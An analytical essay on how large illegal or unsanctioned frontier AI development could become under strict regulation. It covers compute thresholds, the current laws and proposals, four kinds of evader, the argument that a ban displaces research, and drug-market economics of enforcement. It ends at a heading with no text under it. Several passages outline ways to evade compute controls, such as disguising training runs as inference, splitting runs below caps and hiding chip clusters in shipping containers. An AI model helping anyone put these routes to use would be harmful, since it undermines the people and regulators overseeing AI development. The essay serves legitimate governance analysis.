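# Black-market and unsanctioned AI development under strict regulation: how large it could become and what enforcement does to it

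## What is unsanctioned AI development, and who might do it?

Unsanctioned AI development means building or substantially improving an AI model in breach of a law, licence or international agreement that applies to the developer. Examples include a laboratory that trains a model without the required licence and a government that runs a secret AI programme after signing a treaty that prohibits it. The term excludes fraud committed with a lawful chatbot, because the offence is in how the model is used rather than in its development.

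Researchers, campaigners and, since autumn 2026, members of the US Congress have proposed strict limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under such limits, some work would probably continue in secret or in countries with looser rules. Whether the limits are worth imposing depends partly on how much work would continue and how good the resulting models would be.

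### What it takes to build a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights step by step until the network performs well on its training data. FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, measures the size of a training run, while FLOP/s measures the speed of the machines. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Nvidia's H100 is the common unit for comparing chips, and an "H100-equivalent" is any hardware with the capacity of one H100.

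Rough arithmetic can convert the legal thresholds into numbers of chips and training time. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that peak, 10,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^26 in nine or ten months. Reaching 10^27 within a year takes about 80,000 chips. Sixteen chips running all year perform only about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

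*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, before the building and networking. They would also draw about 10 megawatts continuously, roughly the demand of 8,000 American homes. Buyers also have few suppliers to choose from. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), notes that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration is the main reason most proposals regulate hardware rather than software, which anyone can copy.

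Skilled researchers are scarce too. Barnett argues that so few can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. That protection weakens as AI systems take over more of the research.

A model that took 10,000 chips to train needs only a handful for inference, which is running the finished model. The weights of the largest open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and alter, take up about one terabyte and fit on a single ordinary disk. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, meaning that a model's owner cannot prove to a rival that no copy survives. A government therefore has a much better chance of stopping people from training a model than of stopping its use afterwards.

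The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time as methods improve. The estimates that Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. A developer with a tenth of the compute now needed for a fixed target would reach it in about two years at the low rate and about seven months at the high rate. A range this wide is a serious problem for forecasting what a small hidden project could achieve.

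### From reporting duties to a ban

"Strict regulation" can mean a reporting rule, a licensing rule or a ban, and each makes a different act illegal. Under a reporting rule, a company may train any model it likes, but it breaks the law if it fails to report the training or reports it falsely. Under a licensing rule, the same training run is illegal unless a regulator has approved it, and under a ban no regulator can approve it.

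A regulator could require licences at several points. It could grant one licence before development begins and impose conditions through training and deployment, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare describes. But if the licence covers only release, a company can train a powerful model and keep it in-house without breaking any rule. ControlAI, the campaign group behind Andrea Miotti's plan *A Narrow Path*, would close that gap. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences: one for training, one for data centres and cloud providers, and one for building applications on a licensed model.

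Most schemes apply above a compute threshold, because authorities can measure compute before anyone knows what a model can do. The thresholds in proposed bans alone range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP | Developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents; training stays lawful |
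| California SB 53 | Law | 10^26 FLOP | Developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue; training stays lawful |
| Scher and colleagues | Proposal | 10^22 FLOP; 10^24 FLOP; more than 16 H100-equivalents | Approval and monitoring from 10^22; ban above 10^24; larger clusters only in monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Pause on training above the ceiling |
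| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s; 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s | Licences at the lower pair; ban at the higher pair |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s; 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Reporting at the lower pair; hard caps at the higher pair |

The last three rows need some explanation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) design a "pause button" for large training runs, but they cite 10^25 FLOP only as the kind of ceiling that regulatory proposals often contain. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, and their comparison is also the source for Miotti's upper pair of figures. Aguirre's figures come from Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, where the FLOP/s limits apply to a model's operating speed, not the size of a data centre.

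The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues sets the strictest limit. Under it, repeating the training run of either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models of 2025, would be an offence. Scher and colleagues estimate that these runs took 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. The agreement would also restrict some research into algorithms, so a scientist could breach it without training anything. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP interferes with far less ordinary work, but it leaves much more room for methods to improve within that limit.

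The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for rules that apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount, which would cover a developer who keeps every model just below a FLOP limit. Intent is also a problem, since a developer can always deny having aimed at anything forbidden. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, therefore presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

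As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union restricts frontier training itself. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt unreleased research. US federal measures are still voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Six companies then signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, September 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the signatories accepted an end-of-month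 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Government practice may already be stricter than the written rules. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration does now. They say two other proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft comes closest to regulating training, because it would let a federal testing body limit how fast a company's capabilities or inputs may grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

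Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Roll Call covered on 23 September in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the bill would require permits for work on "advanced" AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years and ten-year bans from the industry. Until Congress passes a law of this kind, an American company cannot commit the offence of unsanctioned AI development. It can only break related rules, such as a state reporting duty or the export controls on chips.

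### Four kinds of evader

States are the best-funded actors that might run a covert project. A state can stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, place them in military data centres and turn inspectors away on grounds of national security. Barnett lists all three as ways governments could lose track of hardware. A state would do this to gain a military or economic lead, or because it suspects a rival is already cheating. A large site is hard to hide from satellites, but the state controls its own airspace, its police and much of what its newspapers print. A government that signed a treaty and trains above the limit breaks international law, though its engineers may be obeying domestic law. The treaty does not bind a government that never signed, but Scher and colleagues expect their coalition to use economic sanctions against holdouts where incentives fail.

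A licensed company that hides work from its regulator already has chips, power and staff, and a plausible reason to have them. Its motive is competition. The location of its facility is known, so it has to hide what the machines are doing, for instance by declaring a training run as inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that a developer could also get around per-chip limits by splitting one large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. The company breaks the national law of the country where it holds its licence or runs its machines. Under ControlAI's scheme, a developer that builds a forbidden capability could lose its licences and face prosecution, and the regulator could delete its systems.

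Moving abroad is a different kind of evasion, and it may involve no crime. Keep the Future Human concedes that developers can generally escape a local prohibition by moving, which is why Aguirre wants the prohibitions to be international. A company that moves brings its money and know-how but has to find chips and electricity again. It wants to stay in business, often openly. Training is lawful there if the host country permits it. The company breaks the law of its old home only if that law applies to its citizens abroad, or if it takes controlled chips or technology with it. It can also be subject to the law where its customers are, because the EU AI Act binds anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever the training took place. Lawful relocation is therefore displacement, the movement of an activity to another place, rather than unsanctioned development in the strict sense,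 though a government that wanted the work to stop may see little difference.

Private and criminal groups have the fewest resources. They could realistically start with a few rented or smuggled chips and a downloaded model, but not with 10,000 chips. Some would want money, others a model without safeguards, and a few would object to the ban on principle. They are also the hardest to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container, without cooling equipment that would make it look different from the outside. What is illegal depends heavily on the wording of the law. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, having a private cluster of 17 H100s outside a monitored site would be an offence even if nobody had switched it on, but a group that only ran an existing open-weight model on a smaller cluster would not be breaking the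 rules.

Real cases will mix these types. A smuggler may supply a state laboratory, and a company may hide its work with the quiet consent of the government that is supposed to inspect it.

### Three measures of size

"How large" can refer to the number of actors, the amount of compute they use, or the capability of the models they produce. A black market can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Suppose that 1,000 groups each secretly ran 16 H100s. Together they would own 16,000 chips worth about $500 million, which could fairly be called a booming black market. But no single group could put more than about 2 × 10^23 FLOP into a model in a year, a fifth of the lowest ban threshold in the table. A single state with 100,000 chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in under ten months.

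The number of possible offenders depends partly on the compute limit the law sets. Only very large organisations could exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but sixteen chips could exceed 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks. Lowering the limit therefore increases the number of possible offenders even if nobody changes what they do, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as that number grows.

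Total compute is a better guide to what a hidden sector could do, but only if one knows how it is divided. Chips scattered among rivals cannot train one large model unless their owners cooperate over long distances. Such cooperation is becoming more practical. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work in which training across multiple sites performed comparably with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines. A hidden cluster may also run only inference, which adds users but no new models.

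Capability matters most to anyone worried about a single dangerous model, and it is the hardest of the three to infer from outside. A group that starts from a strong open-weight model inherits capability that somebody else paid for, so a small budget may still produce a capable model. How far a hidden project lags behind the legal frontier also depends on whether the law lets licensed companies keep advancing. If it does, the project has to catch up with improving models while using fewer chips. If a ban freezes the legal frontier, every improvement in the project's methods narrows the gap.

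## Would a ban push AI research underground or abroad?

Opponents of a ban often argue that it would move frontier research instead of stopping it. The claim gained attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. It is now common in Washington. In September 2026, the Speaker of the US House warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead (Digital Journal, *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead*, 2026). In late November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland quotes him and disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

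### The displacement argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A ban will not bind everyone. Some governments will refuse to sign, and some actors will accept the rules in public and break them in secret.
2. Whoever continues gains power or money at the expense of those who stop, so some will choose to continue.
3. They will be able to continue, because they can hide the work or do it in another country.
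4. They will be more secretive and less careful than those who stop.
5. Development will therefore go on at nearly the same pace, in more dangerous hands.

*Against an AI Research Moratorium*, an essay opposing the 2023 proposal, argues that every power-seeking group could join the moratorium, openly refuse, or "stealth-defect" by promising to stop and carrying on. Groups that complied would lose ground to the stealth-defectors. The essay therefore predicts a covert arms race among the most paranoid groups, and doubts that development would slow much, because many of them can fund large research budgets from past success.

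Other critics of a pause expect the work to move to countries with looser rules. They predict that illegal labs in the pausing countries would train on hardware in countries that have not paused. The least safety-minded researchers would join foreign labs, perhaps without leaving home, and governments outside the agreement would promote AI research while they have a chance to leap ahead. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argues that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, and that even at home, breaches would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower because data and computing power have endless lawful uses.

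All of this is reasoning from incentives. Nobody in this debate could point to a measured case, because no government had banned frontier training.

### What secrecy costs

Supporters of a ban reply that research slows down when it is hidden, and some would be glad if the whole field went underground. They picture progress as a chain of breakthroughs, each of which requires knowing the last. Groups that work openly can build on each other's discoveries, but a hidden cell cannot share its findings with outsiders. If 1,000 researchers split into 100 isolated cells of ten, each cell has to make every breakthrough itself, and most of the researchers' work repeats what another cell has already done.

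A hidden group also cannot advertise jobs, raise money from ordinary investors or sell a service to the public. Hiring is especially awkward because, as one commenter on *Against an AI Research Moratorium* observes, an employer cannot ask candidates whether they would keep an illegal project secret without revealing that there is one. Another commenter cites the pages of names in OpenAI's GPT-4 report as a sign of how many people could blow the whistle. A counterexample raised in the same discussion is Volkswagen, a large company that hid deliberate emissions cheating from regulators.

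The essay partly agrees that secrecy hampers research. Instead of a moratorium, it proposes fully open development, with concealment treated as a crime, arguing that secret work tends to be slower and to contain more persistent mistakes. That is hard to reconcile with its prediction that a moratorium would barely slow anyone down. Open development would also have cheats, because a secret lab could read everyone else's work and publish nothing.

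Even a lab that successfully evades a moratorium may reach a given capability later than the leading labs would have without one. According to one reply to the essay, if the three leading labs stop and the fourth continues in secret, the delay equals the leaders' head start plus the time the fourth loses to secrecy. As an invented example, suppose the leaders would have reached some capability in two years and the fourth lab in three. If secrecy makes the fourth lab's work take 50% longer, it gets there after four and a half years, which is two and a half years later than without the moratorium. The real delay could be longer if the fourth lab had been learning from the leaders' published work, or shorter if it hired their staff.

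*Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a ban but concedes that no law can keep scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some might set up an underground network to share results. Such a network would partly offset the harm that isolation does to research, though each new member would add to the risk of exposure. The supplement also concedes that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, enforcement would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. It therefore calls for banning not only large training runs but also research into more efficient algorithms. It supposes that a ban on publishing such algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all corporations. That figure is a guess, and it is a share of people, not of computing power or talent.

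### Who has the motive and the means?

The displacement argument holds only if the same actor has a reason to continue, the ability to do so and a disregard for safety. That combination is less common among the four kinds of evader than the argument implies.

States have the strongest motive to continue, at least if they expect to control what they build. A government that believes superintelligence would kill its own citizens has no reason to build it first, so the incentive depends on beliefs that a treaty negotiation might change. States also avoid several of the obstacles described above, because they need no customers or investors and can put researchers under secrecy laws. They still have to find chips and scarce experts. A state that never signed the treaty would find the work even easier, because it would not have to hide it. It is uncertain whether a state project would be less careful,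 since it could impose strict security on its staff but would have no outside critics.

A licensed company already has the machines and people it would need to cheat. If its rivals have really stopped, though, it has less reason to, because it does not need to race to keep its customers. Selling a conspicuously better model would also invite questions about how it was trained. The company could use the model internally, but it would have to trust every employee who knew to keep the secret, with its licence and existing business at stake. The worry about carelessness is fairly convincing for such a company, because it can hardly send outside testers a model it is hiding from its regulator.

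A company that moves abroad avoids most of the disadvantages of secrecy, because it can publish, recruit and sell wherever the law allows. How careful it is depends on the host country's rules and on the company itself. The argument that a ban would push research abroad gives no general reason to expect these companies to be careless.

Private and criminal groups have many motives to develop AI despite a ban and would plausibly be careless, but they lack the chips to work at the frontier. They are more likely to alter an existing open-weight model than to train a new one that rivals the best.

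### When would the remaining work be more dangerous?

Even if some AI research continued after a ban, there could be less of it, and the total danger could be lower. Let *s* be the share of the work that survives the ban, and let *k* be the number of times more dangerous each unit of it becomes. The total danger is then *s* × *k* times what it was before, so it rises only if *k* exceeds 1/*s*. If a tenth of the work survives, each unit has to become more than ten times as dangerous for the total to rise. If a thousandth survives, each unit has to become more than a thousand times as dangerous.

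This sum works for harms that add up across many projects, such as fraud or small accidents. It is a poor guide to a single catastrophe, because one reckless project might be enough. In that case the best surviving project matters far more than the total, and a ban makes things worse if three conditions hold:

- the project still reaches a dangerous level of capability;
- it takes fewer precautions than the lawful lab that would otherwise have got there first;
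- the world has not used the delay well enough to make up for the difference.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) explains how the first condition could come true. Algorithmic research is much harder for governments to monitor than chips. As algorithms improve, compute that escapes the controls can do more, provided its owners have access to the best methods. A ban that controls hardware but lets scientists keep publishing more efficient algorithms would therefore let a hidden project use improvements it could not make alone. Banning the research too would slow these improvements, but it would restrict far more people.

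The value of the delay is also disputed. Critics of a pause argue that safety researchers would learn little from it because they would have to test their ideas on old models. Carlsmith thinks time is essential and that a wiser civilisation would be showing a good deal of restraint. But he expects it to be difficult to design international institutions that allow safety research during a slowdown and approve further steps afterwards, and he worries about ceding ground to authoritarian regimes.

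Some supporters of a pause try to plan for defection. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that resumes training if its rivals do not follow. The company would move its researchers to safety and product work instead of dismissing them, which should also leave fewer for competitors to hire. This plan limits what the company loses to rivals that openly keep training, but it helps less against rivals that train in secret. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they had stopped, and Irving accepts that companies rarely act on such evidence.

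Lifland applies a similar idea to governments. He thinks the United States should pause first, despite foreign competition, and then try very hard to negotiate a treaty with China to slow down. If China seems determined to race regardless, the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

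### How often do firms move to escape rules?

Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, compares AI to offshore finance in *Offshore* (2023). In his example, a company that wants to produce election disinformation forbidden in its home country could use a holding company in Bermuda. The holding company would run an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a leased Brazilian data centre and send the profits to Guernsey. Nussbaum also points to shipping, where owners register vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid safety and labour rules. He argues that if governments struggle to regulate something as large and visible as a ship, they will find AI even harder to regulate.

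The comparison with shipping and finance fits the use of AI better than frontier training. A shipowner can register the same ship under another flag, and money can cross borders in seconds, but a developer escaping a training ban has to run tens of thousands of chips somewhere else. Nussbaum acknowledges that the most effective systems are large, expensive and mostly held by firms with much to lose, but he expects the systems to become smaller and spread.

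Environmental economists have tested whether strict rules drive dirty industries to countries with lax ones, an idea known as the "pollution haven" hypothesis. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared firms that the Clean Air Act amendments affected to different degrees. The amendments caused regulated firms to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. Heavily regulated firms did not particularly favour developing countries, so they were not simply looking for the weakest rules.

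*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. But for the average industry, regulation explained only about 10 percent of the growth in trade.

Some industries move abroad much more readily than the average. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) examines battery recycling after the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, Mexican recycling plants increased production, and the health of newborns within two miles of those plants got worse.

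These studies suggest that relocation happens but is usually partial, though they do not provide a forecast for AI. Most of the rules studied made production more expensive without forbidding it. A ban would give firms a much stronger reason to leave, so 5 or 10 percent may be far too low. But relocating could also be harder for a frontier developer, which depends on a handful of chip suppliers, than for a manufacturer that could buy machinery in many countries.

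AI companies have so far tended to respond to local rules by withholding products. OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the country's data-protection authority intervened, an episode Nussbaum cites. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there the same year, citing EU competition law. In each case European users waited or went without while development continued elsewhere. The rules governed what companies could offer to the public or do with people's data, so the cases are weak evidence of how a developer would react if its own government prohibited training.

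### What holds a developer in place, and who would take it in?

A company can move its legal home more easily than its machines, but even that costs money. A German AI start-up spent millions moving its parent company out of the United States, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). Registering in another country would not help a company avoid a ban that applies wherever its chips are.

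A developer that moves a cluster of 100,000 H100s abroad needs about 100 megawatts of power, a building with cooling and a fast network, and a country willing to tolerate the work. Bitcoin miners moved their hardware out of China after the 2021 ban, but a government that prohibits frontier training can also block the export of chips. A developer that buys new chips abroad would depend on the same few manufacturers, most of which are in countries that might join the ban.

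Staff are more mobile, since researchers can emigrate and some can work for a foreign lab from home. The need for customers does more to keep a company from moving, because a developer that relocates to a small country without a ban will still want to sell in America, Europe or Asia, and governments there can close their markets to it. A ban by one country therefore leaves developers many more places to go than a ban by the countries that control the chips and most of the demand.

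A country would have good reasons to offer to host AI developers. Brookings lists technical advances, know-how and jobs among other countries' gains from an American moratorium, and Nussbaum notes that the small states that register foreign ships benefit extensively. Since June 2026, governments have also had another reason to want a frontier developer on their own soil.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reasons but said it was complying and had to disable both models for every customer. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that the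 US government refused Britain's request for an exemption.

Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore establishing Anthropic within the bloc, and offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain how this could be done and admitted that people would doubt it was possible, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). His offer did not include chips. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, describes legal stability as Europe's new attraction but questions whether it can replace American compute.

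The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They had lasted eighteen days, long enough for a foreign government to issue an invitation but far too short for a frontier developer to move. The order also restricted who could use two finished models but did not restrict training. A permanent ban on training would give Anthropic or a rival a much stronger reason to accept such an invitation.

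## How does enforcement change the size of an illegal market?

A developer who defies a ban without moving abroad still needs chips, and under strict rules would often have to buy them illegally. Police and customs officers rarely stop an illegal trade altogether, but they can make it riskier and more expensive, which drives out some buyers and sellers. Economists developed their models of this process mainly by studying illegal drugs, so the models need some adjustment for AI.

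### Probability and severity of punishment

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as a choice like any other. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Suppose an offence brings an income *Y*, the courts convict the offender with probability *p*, and the punishment is equivalent to losing a sum *f*. The expected utility of the offence, meaning its average worth to the offender, is then:

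*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Here *U* is how much the offender values a given income. Raising *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive, and so does better pay in lawful work.

A 10 percent chance of losing $1 million and a 50 percent chance of losing $200,000 both cost an offender $100,000 on average. The rare, heavy penalty does more to deter offenders who dislike risk, while the higher chance of conviction does more to deter those who enjoy it.

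Becker cites two early studies that compared rates of seven serious crimes across American states. Offences were fewer where punishment was more likely or more severe, and likelihood usually had the larger effect. A 1 percent increase in either generally went with a fall of less than 1 percent in offences. Later research mostly agrees that likelihood matters more. But these findings come from crimes such as burglary and robbery, and nobody has measured how AI developers respond to the likelihood or severity of punishment.

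Governments are often tempted to rely on long sentences because they seem cheaper than more police. Becker's model even implies that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. A practical obstacle is that some offenders are what lawyers call "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay a large fine. This could easily be true of a small smuggling firm, but not of a licensed AI company with valuable assets. Becker also notes that people who could earn more outside prison lose more by being sent there. Leading AI researchers are very well paid, so the same sentence should deter them more than it deters a street dealer, provided they can still find lawful work.

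### The break-even price

Reuter and Kleiman applied similar reasoning to drug markets in their 1986 essay "Risks and Prices". *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, by Caulkins and Reuter (2010), restates their argument that dealers are in business to make money, so they pass the costs of enforcement on to their customers. Those costs include compensation for personal danger, just as deep-sea divers earn more than builders. If dealers face a 50 percent chance of a prison term that they would accept only for $500,000, they need an extra $250,000, called a risk premium, to stay in the trade.

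A formula in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, by Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), shows how these costs combine. In simplified notation, a chip smuggler pays *C* for each chip and *h* for handling and concealment, and expects to lose *F* per chip in penalties. The authorities seize a share *s* of the chips, so the smuggler can sell only the remaining 1 − *s*. To break even at a price *P*, the smuggler needs *P* × (1 − *s*) to equal *C* + *h* + *F*, which gives:

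*P* = (*C* + *h* + *F*) / (1 − *s*)

Competition keeps the price near this level. If it rises higher, more smugglers enter the trade, and if it falls lower, some give up.

In an invented example, *C* is 100, *h* is 10 and *F* is 5. If the authorities seize 10 percent of the chips, the break-even price is 115 / 0.9, or about 128. If they seize 30 percent, it is 115 / 0.7, or about 164, an increase of 29 percent. To get the same increase while still seizing only 10 percent, they would have to raise the expected penalty from 5 to about 38.

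The example keeps *F* constant for simplicity. In the original model, the authorities also punish the people whose goods they seize, so the expected penalty rises with the seizure rate. A penalty of 50 for each seized chip would cost the smuggler 5 per chip shipped at the lower rate and 15 at the higher one. The final price would then be about 179.

The goods themselves account for a smaller share of the price of cocaine than of chips. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that the wholesale price in Colombia made up only 1 percent of the American retail price of cocaine in 1990. Compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent, and for the risk of violence another 33 percent. A courier company would carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but smuggling added about $13,500 to the price of a kilogram of cocaine.

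Seizures should therefore hurt chip smugglers more than drug smugglers. Traffickers can replace a lost kilogram of cocaine cheaply near its source, but a lost H100 costs roughly $30,000 to replace. The risk of prison should raise chip prices less than drug prices, because one person can handle such valuable cargo. Suppose a smuggler moves 1,000 H100s a year and wants an extra $1 million for that risk. That adds $1,000 per chip, or about 3 percent of its price. Seizing a tenth of the chips would add about 11 percent.

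### Why elasticity decides the result

The price elasticity of demand determines how much a higher price shrinks the market. It is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 1 percent price increase reduces purchases by about half a percent. Demand is inelastic if purchases change by a smaller percentage than the price, and elastic if they change by a larger one. The table shows what happens in the example when the seizure rate rises from 10 to 30 percent and the price rises by 29 percent.

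| Elasticity | Chips that buyers receive | Buyers' total spending | Chips seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Down 12% | Up 13% | 3.4 times as many |
| −1 | Down 22% | Unchanged | 3 times as many |
| −1.5 | Down 31% | Down 12% | 2.6 times as many |

If demand is inelastic, tougher enforcement reduces the number of chips delivered but increases the total amount buyers spend. Smugglers in this case buy 13 percent more chips than before, to replace the ones they lose. Seizures roughly triple in all three cases, so a government could not tell from a record number of seized chips whether the number reaching buyers had fallen by an eighth or by a third.

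Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at roughly −0.5, though they warn that the estimates are unreliable. At that elasticity, they argue, a war on drugs is worth fighting only if drug use does more than twice as much harm to others as the good it does users. Supporters of AI regulation would disagree about whether illegal AI meets the same test. Someone who thinks an illegal model could cause a global catastrophe will say it easily does, but someone who mainly worries about fraud may not.

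Elasticity also tends to grow over time, because buyers take a while to change their habits or find alternatives. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study of opium in Taiwan between 1895 and 1945 that found an elasticity of about −0.5 in the short run and −1.4 in the long run. In a market like that, tougher enforcement would at first increase what buyers spend and later reduce it.

Becker and colleagues also find that a tax on lawful sales can reduce consumption more than the best-designed ban, because illegal sellers then have to compete with lawful ones. A government could apply this to AI by selling expensive licences for training runs it is willing to tolerate. Licences would not help with models that the government wants nobody to build.

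### Which AI buyers would pay more?

No study has measured the elasticity of demand for illegal compute, and two papers make conflicting assumptions about demand for lawful AI services. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes demand is inelastic, with an elasticity between −0.2 and −0.7, on the grounds that compute is a small part of what AI services are worth. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes demand is elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

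*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand from real sales. It used daily differences in price between companies that offer the same model, and found that a 1 percent price increase reduced a company's sales of that model by slightly more than 1 percent. Some of the lost customers presumably switched to another seller, so demand for AI as a whole is probably less elastic. The estimate is preliminary, and because it covers the use of finished models, it may be a poor guide to demand for training chips.

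States probably have the least elastic demand. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, so a 29 percent increase would add about $900 million. A large state that believed its security depended on the project could pay that, and a rival's lawful cloud service would not be a substitute for hardware the state controlled.

Leading laboratories would also be reluctant to buy fewer chips, since they need them to compete and the possible rewards are very large, but their budgets limit what they can buy. If a laboratory spends a fixed sum on chips, its elasticity of demand is exactly −1, so it buys 22 percent fewer chips when the price rises 29 percent. Its demand is inelastic only if it gets more money when prices rise, which is less likely for a secret project that cannot approach ordinary investors.

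Start-ups, universities and criminal groups have more alternatives. They may be able to rent chips from a lawful cloud provider, buy less powerful domestic chips, or download an open-weight model instead of training their own. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less to use than closed models of the same measured capability, yet consistently handled less than 30 percent of the text processed on the marketplace they studied. Many customers evidently did not consider the two equivalent.

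Ordinary businesses switch to cheaper products when they can. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. Frontier models' share of AI use among Ramp's American customers fell from about 53 percent in early August 2026 to 45 percent by September. Some companies had started steering their staff towards mid-priced models. These customers had good legal alternatives, which a developer determined to train a forbidden model would lack.

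Illegal training may not decline even if demand for smuggled chips is elastic, because some buyers can get computing power elsewhere. A criminal group that runs an existing open-weight model instead of buying smuggled chips has stopped training, but a company that switches to domestic chips may continue the same forbidden project more slowly. A developer could also rent lawful cloud computing for an illegal run if the provider did not check its purpose. Higher chip prices would probably drive out small buyers first, while the best-funded projects kept buying or found another source.

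### How far has drug enforcement raised prices?

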